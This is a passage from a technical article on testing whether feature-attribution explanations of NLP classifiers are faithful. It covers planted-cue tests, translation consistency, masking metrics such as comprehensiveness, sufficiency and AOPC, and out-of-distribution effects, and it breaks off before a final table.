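The exchange showed that very different attention weights can accompany the same predictions, at least for recurrent classifiers on some tasks. The weights therefore can't provide the one true account of a prediction. Jain and Wallace also softened their wording, and the published version of their paper leaves out an earlier claim that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the output. The exchange did not settle whether the words with high attention are the ones the prediction depended on, which Wiegreffe and Pinter called the ultimate question. In AIhub's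 *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), they cautioned against "a one-size-fits-all stance".

People still use attention as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) cites the argument that an explanation need not be the only one, and tests its attention scores by removing the most attended sentences and checking whether the predictions change. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives a reason for caution with newer models. It studies a language model told not to use a certain word. In the cases where the model was most inclined to use the word, the average attention on its mention in the instruction was 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it failed. Attention on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. Averages over many attention heads could hide a difference in a few, but a heatmap of these averages would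 look the same whether or not the instruction worked.

### Planted cues with a known answer

*Order in the Court* (2021) recounts that by 2020 Bastings and Filippova were asking why researchers worried so much about attention when there were other importance measures. Those measures needed testing too. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film-review sentence in which the word "eastwood" gets the highest score from the plain gradient, the lowest from LIME and from input times gradient, and a middling one from integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the model associated certain names with certain verdicts could not tell from these scores whether it did.

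They created a case where it is known which tokens determine the label. They invented tokens that occur nowhere in the data, inserted them at random positions in copies of real texts, and set each copy's label by a rule. In the simplest version, one token means "positive" and another means "negative". In a second, the token counts only if another invented token is also present. In a third, both tokens are always present and their order determines the label. The more complicated rules resemble real shortcuts. BERT classifiers trained on IMDB learn to largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a phrase like "3 out of 10", in which no single token is enough to determine the label.

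The altered texts increased each dataset by 20%. Bastings and colleagues then trained models on the mixture and checked that they had learned the rule. On test texts where only the planted tokens predicted the label, these models got at least 99.7% right, while models trained on the original data got 50%. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 0.6 points at most. The planted tokens could therefore serve as the correct explanation, and the researchers counted how many of them each method put at the top of its ranking:

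precision = planted tokens among the top k / k

where k is the number of planted tokens, either one or two. The average precision on IMDB reviews was as follows, for an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) and for BERT:

| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (L2 norm) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
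| Input times gradient | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME (3,000 samples) | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

All these figures are far above chance, since a random ranking would put a single planted token first in about one of every 200 reviews. But the order of the methods depends on the model. The plain gradient was the best for BERT on all three datasets, with a precision of 0.99 or more in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and rule. For the LSTM, the plain gradient usually found only one token of a pair, and on a dataset of toxic comments it found a single planted token 37% of the time. Input times gradient was much better for the LSTM than for BERT.

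The plain gradient's success is surprising, because on the toy sentiment model it did not distinguish "superb" from "the". Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry information past each layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy. This explanation is a guess, and the result comes from a single training run of each model.

Small implementation choices mattered as much as the method. Averaging the components of the gradient instead of taking their norm lowered precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46. On the IMDB ordered pairs, LIME's score rose from 0.44 with 100 samples to 0.70 with 1,000. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline and input times gradient had identical precision on BERT in all nine combinations, between 0.29 and 0.59. Someone who had compared only these two methods might have taken the match as evidence that both were faithful.

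Madsen and colleagues considered planted cues the most valid of the tests before their own, but seriously limited, because a model may behave very differently on texts with the cue than on texts without it. A planted token settles the label by itself, so the model can ignore everything else. An ordinary review may contain ten words that each count a little, some of them toward the opposite label. A method that reliably finds one decisive token may be poor at ranking those ten. The test gives good evidence about whether a method finds shortcuts like the planted one, which is useful to developers, but weaker evidence about anything else.

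Xie and Al-Moubayed found another asymmetry in a similar test on GPT-2's internal features. They edited sentences and checked whether the scores identified the features whose activity had changed. When they added a clause expressing sentiment, a changed feature outscored an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, the figure was 52%, or about chance. If the same holds for tokens, tests that insert a cue will overstate how well methods detect that something is missing.

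### Similar inputs, similar explanations

Another test, which needs no planted tokens, compares a method's explanations of nearly identical texts. If a model makes the same decision about two such texts, it presumably does so for the same reasons, so a faithful method should explain both in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this test more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, because one clear counterexample is enough to raise doubts, while a proof would require checking an enormous number of inputs. An unfaithful method can also pass, for example by always highlighting the first word of a text.

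The test is awkward to apply to language because a word can't be changed slightly, the way every pixel of an image can be brightened slightly. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, used translations instead. They fine-tuned two multilingual models on English sentence pairs to judge whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, then ran them on the same pairs in Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. A separate program matched the words of each translation to the English ones. Where several words corresponded to one English word, they added up the importance scores, so that German "20" and "Uhr" together were compared with "8pm". They rated each explanation method by the average rank correlation between the English scores and the translated ones.

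The correlations ranged from almost 0 to 0.72. LIME had 0.04, leave-one-out 0.15 and the plain gradient 0.57. The result for input times gradient depended on how Zaman and Belinkov reduced the many numbers for each word to a single score. The correlation was 0.06 when they averaged the numbers, which keeps the sign, and 0.72 when they took the L2 norm, which discards the sign.

The second-highest correlation, 0.70, came from scoring each word by the size of the model's internal activations at that word. This score ignores the prediction, so it cannot show why the model chose one class over another. Its high correlation suggests that the test partly measures a stable property of the words themselves.

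A faithful explanation can also fail the test. Madsen and colleagues objected in 2024 that a model need not treat all languages alike, because each has its own grammar and its own misleading patterns in the data. Suppose a model has learned from English examples that "not" signals a contradiction, but has not learned this about the French "ne ... pas". Faithful explanations of its English and French predictions should then differ, which would lower their score on the test.

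Zaman and Belinkov found an average correlation of 0.36 to 0.41 for the four main languages, but 0.14 for Thai, 0.25 for Urdu and 0.27 for Swahili, on which the models were also less accurate. Either the explanations are worse in those languages or the models process them differently, and the test can't distinguish the two.

### Why researchers wanted a test on ordinary data

The tests rank the methods differently. LIME found most of the planted tokens in BERT, but its scores were almost completely inconsistent across translations. The plain gradient did fairly well on both tests with BERT-like models, but poorly on the LSTM. Input times gradient, a common default, did badly on both tests with BERT-like models when used in its usual signed form. A developer therefore needs a way to check a method on their own model and data, rather than relying on its results elsewhere.

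In 2024, Madsen and colleagues listed requirements for a faithfulness test. It should not assume that the true explanation is already known, and it should measure faithfulness for the specific model being explained, down to individual inputs. It should use only the original data, and only inputs of a kind the model was trained to handle. It should also take little compute and work for any classification task. Comparing explanation methods with each other fails the first requirement, because it assumes that one of them is already right. Tests with planted cues require a model trained on altered data, so their results may not carry over to the model in use. Tests that use translations work only for multilingual models and datasets.

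Removing the highlighted words from ordinary texts and checking whether the model then does worse avoids all three of these problems. It also directly tests the question that the attention debate left open, and Madsen and colleagues found that attention passes a test of this kind on some tasks. The hardest requirement to meet with this method is that the inputs be familiar to the model, since an ordinary classifier has not been trained on reviews with their key words missing.

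## The masking test, premise by premise

To run a masking test, a researcher masks the words that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the model's performance drops. The researcher then does the same with an equal number of randomly chosen words. If the model relied on the top-ranked words, masking them should lower its performance more than masking the random ones.

The approach comes from image classification. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, wanted an objective way to compare heatmaps, which people had been judging by eye. They replaced small squares of an image with random pixel values, starting with the squares that the heatmap scored highest, and recorded how fast the classifier's score for its predicted class fell. For comparison, they replaced squares in random order. On one of their three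 image collections, heatmaps made from the size of the gradient did worse than the random order. The classifier had learned from a different collection, which may be why its gradients were a poor guide there.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) turned the idea into a benchmark for text, with seven datasets and fixed formulas for two scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are now the most widely used of their kind.

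### What the test assumes

The conclusion that an explanation is right about its highlighted words rests on four premises:

1. If the model relied on a token, losing the token's information makes the output worse.
2. Masking removes that information and changes nothing else.
3. Each token has an importance of its own, so one ranking can order them all.
4. Random tokens show how much harm to expect from an explanation that contains no knowledge of the model.

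If all of these premises hold, a pass means that the highlighted tokens affected the output more than the text's tokens usually do. It doesn't mean the explanation found every important token or put them in the right order. A failure is harder to interpret, because the explanation may have picked the wrong tokens, a premise may be false for this model, or the model may have relied on its tokens so evenly that no ranking could do much better than chance.

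The weakest premise is that masking changes nothing else. Ordinary fine-tuning includes no masked text, so the model may be reacting to the masks themselves. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) showed how much the scores depend on a model's behaviour on incomplete texts. The researchers wrapped a film-review classifier in a program that detects missing words. The program passes complete reviews to the classifier, so their predictions and explanations stay the same. For incomplete reviews, it outputs whatever confidence gives a good score. This raised the comprehensiveness of attention highlights from 0.18 to 0.89, and even randomly chosen words scored 0.65. No ordinary classifier contains such a program, but the experiment shows that a high score alone does not prove that an explanation is better.

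### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the perturbation curve

Let p(x) be the probability that the model assigns, given the text x, to the class it predicted for the complete text. If R is the set of highlighted tokens, then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

An explanation scores well when comprehensiveness is high, meaning the model lost confidence without the highlighted tokens, and sufficiency is low, meaning those tokens alone preserved its confidence. Some researchers, including Hsia and colleagues, reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both. In an example from Hsia and colleagues, a classifier is 70% confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive. Without the highlighted words, its confidence is 40%, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Comprehensiveness can't exceed the original confidence,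 here 0.7, and it is negative if the model becomes more confident without the words.

Both formulas need a set of highlighted tokens, but most importance measures give a score to every token. DeYoung and colleagues first selected the top-scoring tokens, matching the average number that people had marked in the same dataset. They also removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaged the results, so that the final score would depend less on any single cutoff.

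Samek and colleagues' version of this average is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). The curve shows the model's confidence as more and more tokens disappear, starting with the highest-ranked. With N tokens in the text, one common form is

AOPC = (1/N) · Σ [ p(x) − p(x with the top k tokens masked) ], summing over k = 1 to N

If the ranking is good, confidence falls early and the area above the curve is large. Researchers calculate sufficiency in the same way, but they either mask the lowest-ranked tokens first or start from an empty text and add the highest-ranked tokens first.

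Papers run the test differently, so comparing their numbers is risky. DeYoung and colleagues removed at most half the text and got an average comprehensiveness of 0.058 for random rankings on film reviews. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, removed words until none were left and got 0.218 for random rankings on single sentences from reviews. A comprehensiveness of 0.2 would be good in the first experiment but worse than random in the second.

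### The test on the toy sentence

The toy sentiment model makes the procedure easy to check. It adds 2.0 to the logit for "superb", 0.5 for "acting" and −1.5 for "dull", and is 73.1% confident that "The plot is dull but the acting is superb" is positive. Masking one token at a time gives these results:

| Masked token | Confidence in "positive" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.731 | – |
| "superb" | 0.269 | 0.462 |
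| "acting" | 0.622 | 0.109 |
| "dull" | 0.924 | −0.193 |
| any of the other six | 0.731 | 0 |

Masking a random token lowers the model's score by (0.462 + 0.109 − 0.193) / 9 = 0.042 on average. An explanation that names "superb" as the most important word passes the test, because masking it lowers the score eleven times as much. One that names "plot" fails, because masking that word doesn't lower the score.

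Passing the test on one sentence is weak evidence, however. A word picked at random would be "superb" or "acting" two times in nine, and both beat the random average. Researchers therefore average the results over many texts. They also need to average over many random choices, because a single random choice from this sentence could be "superb", and even a perfect explanation would then only tie with it.

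Sufficiency is negative for the same sentence. With only "superb" left, the logit is 2.0 and the confidence is 0.881, so sufficiency is 0.731 − 0.881 = −0.150. The model is more confident with this one word than with the whole sentence because the words that counted against its prediction are gone.

### Why "dull" needs a different reading

Masking "dull" raises the model's confidence by 0.193. Its signed score of −1.5 predicts a rise, because removing a word that opposes the verdict should make the model more confident. The absolute score predicts only a large change in either direction. A fair test of the absolute score therefore compares the size of the change with the average size for a random token, which is (0.462 + 0.109 + 0.193) / 9 = 0.085. "Dull" passes this test. It would fail the usual test, which looks for a drop in confidence, even though the model clearly used the word.

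The problem grows when researchers mask several words in order. The following table shows the model's confidence for a signed ranking, an absolute ranking and the average of all random orders:

| Tokens masked | Signed ranking | Absolute ranking | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.689 |
| 2 | 0.182 | 0.622 | 0.654 |
| 3 | 0.182 | 0.500 | 0.625 |
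| 8 | 0.182 | 0.500 | 0.521 |
| 9 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Both rankings put "superb" first. The signed ranking puts "acting" second and "dull" last, while the absolute ranking puts "dull" second. Masking "dull" restores most of the confidence lost by masking "superb", so after two words the absolute ranking is barely ahead of random, even though its first two words are correctly the ones with the largest effects. The areas over the curves are 0.50 for the signed ranking, 0.24 for the absolute ranking and 0.15 for random.

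A low comprehensiveness score may therefore be weak evidence of how well an absolute importance measure finds influential words. Any test that counts only drops puts gradient norms and attention weights at this disadvantage. Conversely, a reader who sees "dull" in strong colour, without a sign, may wrongly suppose that it supported the positive verdict.

### Confidence, accuracy and the correct label

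All of these scores use the model's confidence in its own prediction. Other masking tests measure accuracy, the share of texts in a labelled dataset for which the model outputs the correct label.

Accuracy misses effects too small to change the verdict. Masking "acting" lowers the toy model's confidence from 73% to 62%, but the verdict remains positive. Accuracy is also measured over a set of texts, so it can't show whether one particular explanation is good. Confidence can be measured for each text, but it often drops only slightly when the model is very sure, even if the explanation is right. In a review with a logit of 6, masking a word that contributes 2.0 to the logit lowers confidence from 99.8% to 98.2%. Masking the same word in the toy sentence lowers it by 46 percentage points.

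A more serious difference appears when the model's prediction is wrong. Suppose the reviewer in the toy example disliked the film, so "positive" is the wrong label. Masking "superb" changes the prediction to "negative" and raises accuracy, even though the explanation correctly identified the word behind the original prediction.

This can distort the results for a whole dataset. For example, a classifier might get 90 of 100 reviews right. Masking the highlighted words reverses all 100 verdicts, while masking random words reverses one in five of both the correct and the incorrect ones. Accuracy falls to 10% in the first case and 74% in the second, a gap of 64 points. Counting how often the model repeats its original verdict instead gives 0% and 80%, a gap of 80 points. If the classifier were right only half the time, reversing every verdict would leave accuracy at 50%, and the test would detect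 no effect.

The formulas in *ERASER* follow the predicted class and so avoid the problem.

### Words that depend on each other

Jacovi and Goldberg call the premise that tokens contribute independently the linearity assumption. They note that parts of the literature use it, but they don't endorse it themselves. The toy model satisfies this assumption because it adds fixed weights, but two ordinary words are enough to violate it.

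Suppose a classifier has learned that "not bad" is mild praise. It might behave like this:

| Words left | Logit | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | 1.5 | 82% |
| "bad" | −2.0 | 12% |
| "not" | 0 | 50% |
| neither | 0 | 50% |

Masking "not" reverses the meaning of the remaining text and lowers the model's confidence by 70 points. Masking "bad" lowers it by 32. These drops add up to 102 points, more than the model's original confidence, yet masking both words lowers confidence by only 32. "Bad" supports the positive verdict after "not" and opposes it otherwise, so a single score for "bad" can be right about only one of these situations.

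In the masking test, an explanation that ranks "not" first gets a higher AOPC than the reverse order, 0.51 compared with 0.32. That ranking is correct in that masking "not" lowers the model's score the most. But a reader who sees "not" in the strongest colour may conclude that the model treats it as a positive word, when the model responded to the pair and "not" has no effect on its own.

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) discusses a similar phrase from a Yelp review, "used to be my favorite". Other researchers had argued that their importance measure was better than leave-one-out and integrated gradients because only theirs marked "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative. A person would read the phrase this way, but the colours can't show whether the model processed it the same way.

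Some interactions also make the order of masking matter. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) describe a small model with four inputs. It adds 0.7 to its output if the first two inputs are both present, and 0.3 if the last two are. Masking the first input lowers the output by 0.7. Masking the second input afterwards doesn't change the output, although it would have lowered it by 0.7 if the second input had been masked first.

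Words often interact, so the assumption of independence is false in general. The test can still be useful when a few words have strong effects that don't depend much on the rest. It also remains fair in one respect, because explanations that select the same words are tested on the same masked texts. The false assumption causes the most trouble when interpreting the individual scores of words that interact.

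### What beating random tokens shows

Masking almost any part of a text can harm a model, so a drop in confidence means little without a comparison. DeYoung and colleagues averaged ten random rankings for each of their datasets. These are some of their results for comprehensiveness:

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
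| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| e-SNLI (comparing two sentences) | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

On FEVER, attention is hardly better than a random ranking, while LIME is far better. On e-SNLI, attention also beats random by this measure, but its sufficiency is worse than random, 0.583 compared with 0.487 (lower is better). On the medical trials, neither attention nor LIME differs much from random. The classifier did poorly on that task, with an F1 score of 0.429, and DeYoung and colleagues noticed that models that performed poorly tended to have small differences between rankings. If a model has not learned which words are decisive, an explanation can't identify them.

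The size of the gap also depends on how many words a model uses. Edin and colleagues compare two linear models with four inputs. The first has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both output 1.0 when all inputs are present, and each model's weights are its correct explanation. The correct explanation scores an AOPC of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, while a random order averages 0.625 for both. The two explanations are equally faithful, but the second scores higher because its model relies mostly on one input, and masking that input first removes most of the output. If all four weights were 0.25, every ranking would score 0.625, so the correct explanation would score no better than a random one.

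Samek and colleagues saw the same effect in photographs. The gap between the heatmap order and the random order was much smaller on two collections with cluttered scenes, where almost every part of the image contained some evidence.

A random ranking is also easy to beat. Most words in a film review are ones like "the" and "is", so a random ranking will often pick them. Someone with a list of emotional words could highlight "superb" and "dull" without ever running the classifier, and would probably beat the random baseline on sentiment. The explanation would be right that those words matter to the model, but the result would not show that the method had extracted anything from the model. The same list might fail on a classifier with an unusual shortcut such as "Posting". Comparing several importance measures on the same model gives a better idea of how much each one has found.

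*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) used a more demanding comparison, random search, which tries many random explanations and keeps the one with the best score. Every method had the same computing budget, and the tests covered two transformer models and six datasets. Of the methods tested, including LIME and integrated gradients, only the paper's own search procedure consistently beat random search. Random search uses the test scores to choose an explanation, an advantage that ordinary importance measures lack. The result therefore means that repeated guessing with feedback can maximise these scores as well as LIME does, not that LIME is no better than guessing.

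### Which tokens matter, and how the model uses them

Even a perfect result doesn't show how a model combines its tokens. A second sentiment classifier might count "superb" only when it is the last word of a text. The toy sentence ends with "superb", and masking keeps every word in its place, so the two classifiers can react identically to every masking of that sentence. Finding the difference between them requires moving the word or trying it in other sentences, such as "A superb cast in a dull film".

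The test also says nothing about whether the model's reasons are good. A faithful explanation of a bad model should look bad.

Ju and colleagues trained a BERT model on RACE, a collection of reading-comprehension questions with four possible answers, and it answered 65.7% correctly. When they replaced each question with an empty text but kept the document and answer options, the model gave its original answer for 64.0% of the items. In most of these cases, its confidence fell by less than 0.1. Highlights that left out the question would look absurd to a teacher, but they would be accurate for many of these items. They would score well on the masking test and show a developer that the model often answers without using the question.

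### A test that is also an importance measure

Another objection is that the masking test doesn't compare explanations with an independent ground truth. If a researcher removes a single token and records the fall in the model's confidence, the result is the token's leave-one-out score, which is itself an importance measure. Ju and colleagues conclude that such tests measure how similar an explanation is to another importance measure, not how faithful it is.

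They supported this with three importance measures on a BERT sentiment classifier, each of which did best in the test that most resembled its own procedure. Leave-one-out deletes words. Marg replaces a word with likely alternatives that BERT suggests. HEDGE scores a span by replacing the rest of the sentence with padding. When the test deleted the highlighted words, leave-one-out had the best AOPC, 0.541 compared with 0.477 for Marg. When the test replaced them with BERT's suggestions, Marg was best, with 0.391 compared with 0.378 for leave-one-out. HEDGE came last in both tests, but had the best score, 0.978, when Ju and colleagues replaced the unimportant words with padding.

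Zhou and Shah argue that if comprehensiveness and sufficiency define a good explanation, we can search directly for the explanation with the best scores. They used beam search, which builds a ranking word by word and keeps the most promising partial rankings at each step. On a RoBERTa sentiment classifier, the searched explanations had a comprehensiveness of 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME, 0.612 for SHAP, 0.525 for integrated gradients, 0.509 for leave-one-out and 0.327 for the plain gradient. The searched explanations also did well on average on other measures, and on tests with known answers, which suggests that the search didn't just exploit quirks of the two scores.

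The circularity is real, but less damaging than Ju and colleagues suggest. Leave-one-out scored well below LIME in Zhou and Shah's comparison, so removing many words together measures something that removing them one at a time doesn't. The claim that masking a set of words will change the output is also a claim about the model itself, and masking those words tests it directly. Hase and colleagues observe that a feature can only be "important" compared with another input in which something else has replaced it, so a test result has to include the replacement method. A masking test can support the claim that certain words matter when they are replaced with masks. It doesn't follow that those words are the model's true reasons, because changing the replacement can change which explanation scores best.

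### Which score is best at spotting a bad explanation

Sufficiency can also disagree with scores other than comprehensiveness. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives an example using the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME was the best of four methods by the number of words that had to be removed before the label changed, but the worst by sufficiency.

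Chan and colleagues proposed choosing between scores by their diagnosticity, the probability that a score rates the more faithful of two explanations higher:

D = P(score rates u above v | u is more faithful than v)

Of course, this requires pairs in which one explanation is known to be more faithful. They paired an explanation from a real importance measure, such as LIME or integrated gradients, with random numbers, and assumed that the real one was more faithful. They proved that if this assumption is wrong with a probability below some ε, the estimated diagnosticity is off by less than ε. With 8,000 pairs for each combination of model and dataset, the averages over three datasets were as follows (the CNN is an older and simpler kind of text classifier):

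| Score | BERT | CNN | Forward passes per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Steady rise in confidence as tokens return | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation with single-token removal | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of tokens removed before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top token changes the label | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

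The last figure is below the 50% expected from a coin toss because of ties. Removing one token rarely changes a label, so both explanations usually score zero. Scores that use the model's confidence reflect smaller effects and avoid most of these ties. Counting the tokens needed to change a label has another weakness, because the label may never change if the model also outputs it for an empty text.

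Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which were among the most diagnostic scores and needed only five forward passes. Yet comprehensiveness rated the random numbers higher in almost a quarter of the pairs. Diagnosticity counts all of these cases as errors, but some may not be. If integrated gradients explains a particular prediction poorly, a good score should sometimes rate it below a random ranking that happens to be better. The comparison may also favor scores that remove tokens, since some of the supposedly faithful explanations came from LIME and leave-one-out, which also remove tokens. People usually want a score to tell two decent explanations apart, which is harder than telling an explanation from random numbers.

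Zaman and Srivastava (2025) created pairs without random numbers in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*. They studied explanations that language models write in sentences, and gave different versions of a model different false information. For example, one version is given the information that Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Asked whether she is a singer, both should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second.

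The study tested seven scores on four tasks with two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. No score was significantly better than chance in all eight combinations of task and model. The most reliable score, which rewords a model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same, was above 50% in all eight, but significantly so in only five. The score closest to masking, which replaces the reasoning with dots, ranged from 27% to 82%.

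These scores evaluate written reasoning, so the results are only weak evidence of how well comprehensiveness works for highlighted tokens. The changes to the models were also unreliable on one task, about analogies between cities and countries. But Zaman and Srivastava confirmed the advantage of measuring confidence. On the fact-checking task, replacing the reasoning with dots had a diagnosticity of 0.8% when they recorded only whether the answer changed, and 82.4% when they measured the change in the model's confidence.

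### Comparing scores between models

Developers can't use raw AOPC scores to tell which of two models has the more faithful explanations, because the best and worst possible scores differ from model to model. The two linear models scored 0.75 and 0.90, even though their explanations were equally correct. Interactions between inputs also affect the best possible score, which is 0.925 for the model that needs both inputs of a pair but only 0.6 for a version that needs either one.

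Edin and colleagues measured these limits for real classifiers on short Yelp reviews by trying every order of the words. The highest possible AOPC averaged around 0.3 for one RoBERTa classifier and 0.8 for one BERT classifier, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first but poor for the second. They found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared raw scores between models.

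Their correction rescales each score by the limits for the same model and text:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

In the toy sentence, the possible scores range from −0.14 to 0.50. The signed ranking has the highest possible score, so its normalised score is 1. The absolute ranking gets 0.60. A random order averages 0.45 rather than 0 because 0 is the score of the worst ranking, which masks "dull" first and "superb" last.

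Trying every order is impossible for longer texts, since even twelve words have about 479 million orders. So Edin and colleagues approximate the limits with a beam search like Zhou and Shah's. With BERT on a fast graphics processor, this took about a minute for 100 words and about ten minutes for 512 tokens. For news classifiers, the search had to be 200 times as wide before the limits became stable, possibly because groups of words had to be removed together to have an effect.

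Across twelve models and five datasets, normalisation often changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations. The correlation between the models' raw and normalised rankings was as low as 0.25, for comprehensiveness on news articles. Rankings of importance measures within a single model changed much less, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.99. A developer choosing an importance measure for one model can therefore usually skip the extra computation for normalisation.

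Models still differed after normalisation. On longer Yelp reviews, the best importance measure reached a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for one BERT classifier and 0.44 for a RoBERTa classifier trained on the same film reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa model fits the measures' assumptions less well, for example because it relies more on interactions between words, but they did not test this. Normalisation also can't correct for a model's reaction to the masks themselves, because the highest and lowest possible scores come from masked texts too.

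## Masked text as text the model was never trained on

If masking half the words in a review lowers a classifier's confidence, the drop may come from removing evidence the classifier was using, or from giving it an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything it was trained on.

### Lost evidence or strange input

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, used photographs to show how large the second effect can be. Their image classifier labelled 76.68% of clean test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every test image with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new classifier, trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way, got 63.53% right. The remaining tenth of each image therefore still held enough information for most of the task, but the first classifier couldn't use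 it because it had never seen such images.

The random baseline corrects for part of this problem. If the harm from masks depends only on their number, it is the same for the highlighted and random versions, and the gap between them still reflects the choice of words. The correction fails if masking some positions is more disruptive than masking others, or if random masking has already reduced accuracy to near chance. The photographs belonged to 1,000 classes, so an accuracy of 0.5% is close to the 0.1% expected by chance, and even a perfect ranking could hardly have lowered it further.

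Masked language models should handle masked text better, since their pretraining masks 12% to 15% of tokens. But Madsen and colleagues point out that the test masks up to 100% of tokens, and that fine-tuning on complete texts is likely to make the model forget what it learned about the mask token.

Madsen and colleagues checked this with texts in which every token was masked. Only the length of the text remains, so a sensible classifier should do at least as well as one that always outputs the most common class. RoBERTa models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse. A statistical test on the models' internal vectors also flagged masked texts as out-of-distribution. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was a partial exception, and they suspect that its 7,542 training examples were too few for the model to forget the mask token completely.

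A model's reaction to missing input can also favour one class, which *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) calls missingness bias. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the example of a classifier that correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out other parts of the scan, the classifier's output changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model outputs each class:

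bias = KL(class frequencies on masked inputs ‖ class frequencies on complete inputs)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if the frequencies are the same. If a classifier outputs "positive" for 50% of complete reviews and 90% of randomly masked ones, the bias is 0.37.

This bias affects explanations as well as tests, because LIME and leave-one-out compute their scores from inputs with parts removed. In the image experiments in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, the bias made LIME's explanations indistinguishable from random ones.

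The bias may be fairly easy to reduce. Sridhar and colleagues left the model unchanged and added a small linear correction to its logits, fitted so that predictions on incomplete inputs matched the original predictions as closely as possible. This consistently reduced the bias on medical images, on tables, and on exam questions answered by the generative model Llama-3.1-8B. The correction receives only the logits, so although it can undo a general lean towards one class, it can't recover evidence in the remaining text that the model didn't use.

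### Whether one model leaves any ambiguity

Hase and colleagues object that, for one trained model, the cause of the drop is unambiguous, because the researcher replaced certain words and the output changed. The question of what would have happened if masked text had been familiar is about a different model, trained on different data.

An experiment by Hooker and colleagues unintentionally supports this objection. They trained a linear model on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, the model's accuracy fell quickly, so this ranking looked good. They present the result as an error of the test.

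But the model did use those 12 features, because all 16 shared a source of noise. If one feature is signal plus noise and another is the noise alone, a linear model can subtract the second from the first to recover the signal. The second feature contains no information about the label, but without it the model can't remove the noise. The ranking was therefore wrong about which features contained information about the label, but the drop in accuracy correctly showed that this model used those 12.

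Hase and colleagues nevertheless oppose testing on unfamiliar inputs, for a different reason based on Jacovi and Goldberg's idea of social misalignment. People expect an importance score to reflect what the model has learned to treat as evidence, not the random numbers its parameters started from or technical settings the developer chose. The training data largely determine the output on familiar text, but the random start and the settings have more influence on unfamiliar text because the model had no data like it to learn from.

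Their example is a BERT model fine-tuned to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word in the input leaves a lone mask token, so the score of every word is

score = p(word) − p(mask)

where p is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the word. The dictionary contains no mask token, so the model can't have learned p(mask) from it.

Suppose the model gives "superb" a 95% probability of being positive and "awful" a 95% probability of being negative. If it happens to output 50% positive for the mask, both words get a score of 0.45. If it outputs 90% positive instead, "superb" gets 0.05 and "awful" gets 0.85, even though the model treats real words the same in both cases.

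The toy sentiment model has the same weakness. Its mask token had a weight of 0 by assumption, but training on complete reviews would not have set any particular value. Take three copies of the model that differ only in this weight, and the review "The plot is dull", which all three classify as negative with 82% confidence. The drops below are in percentage points:

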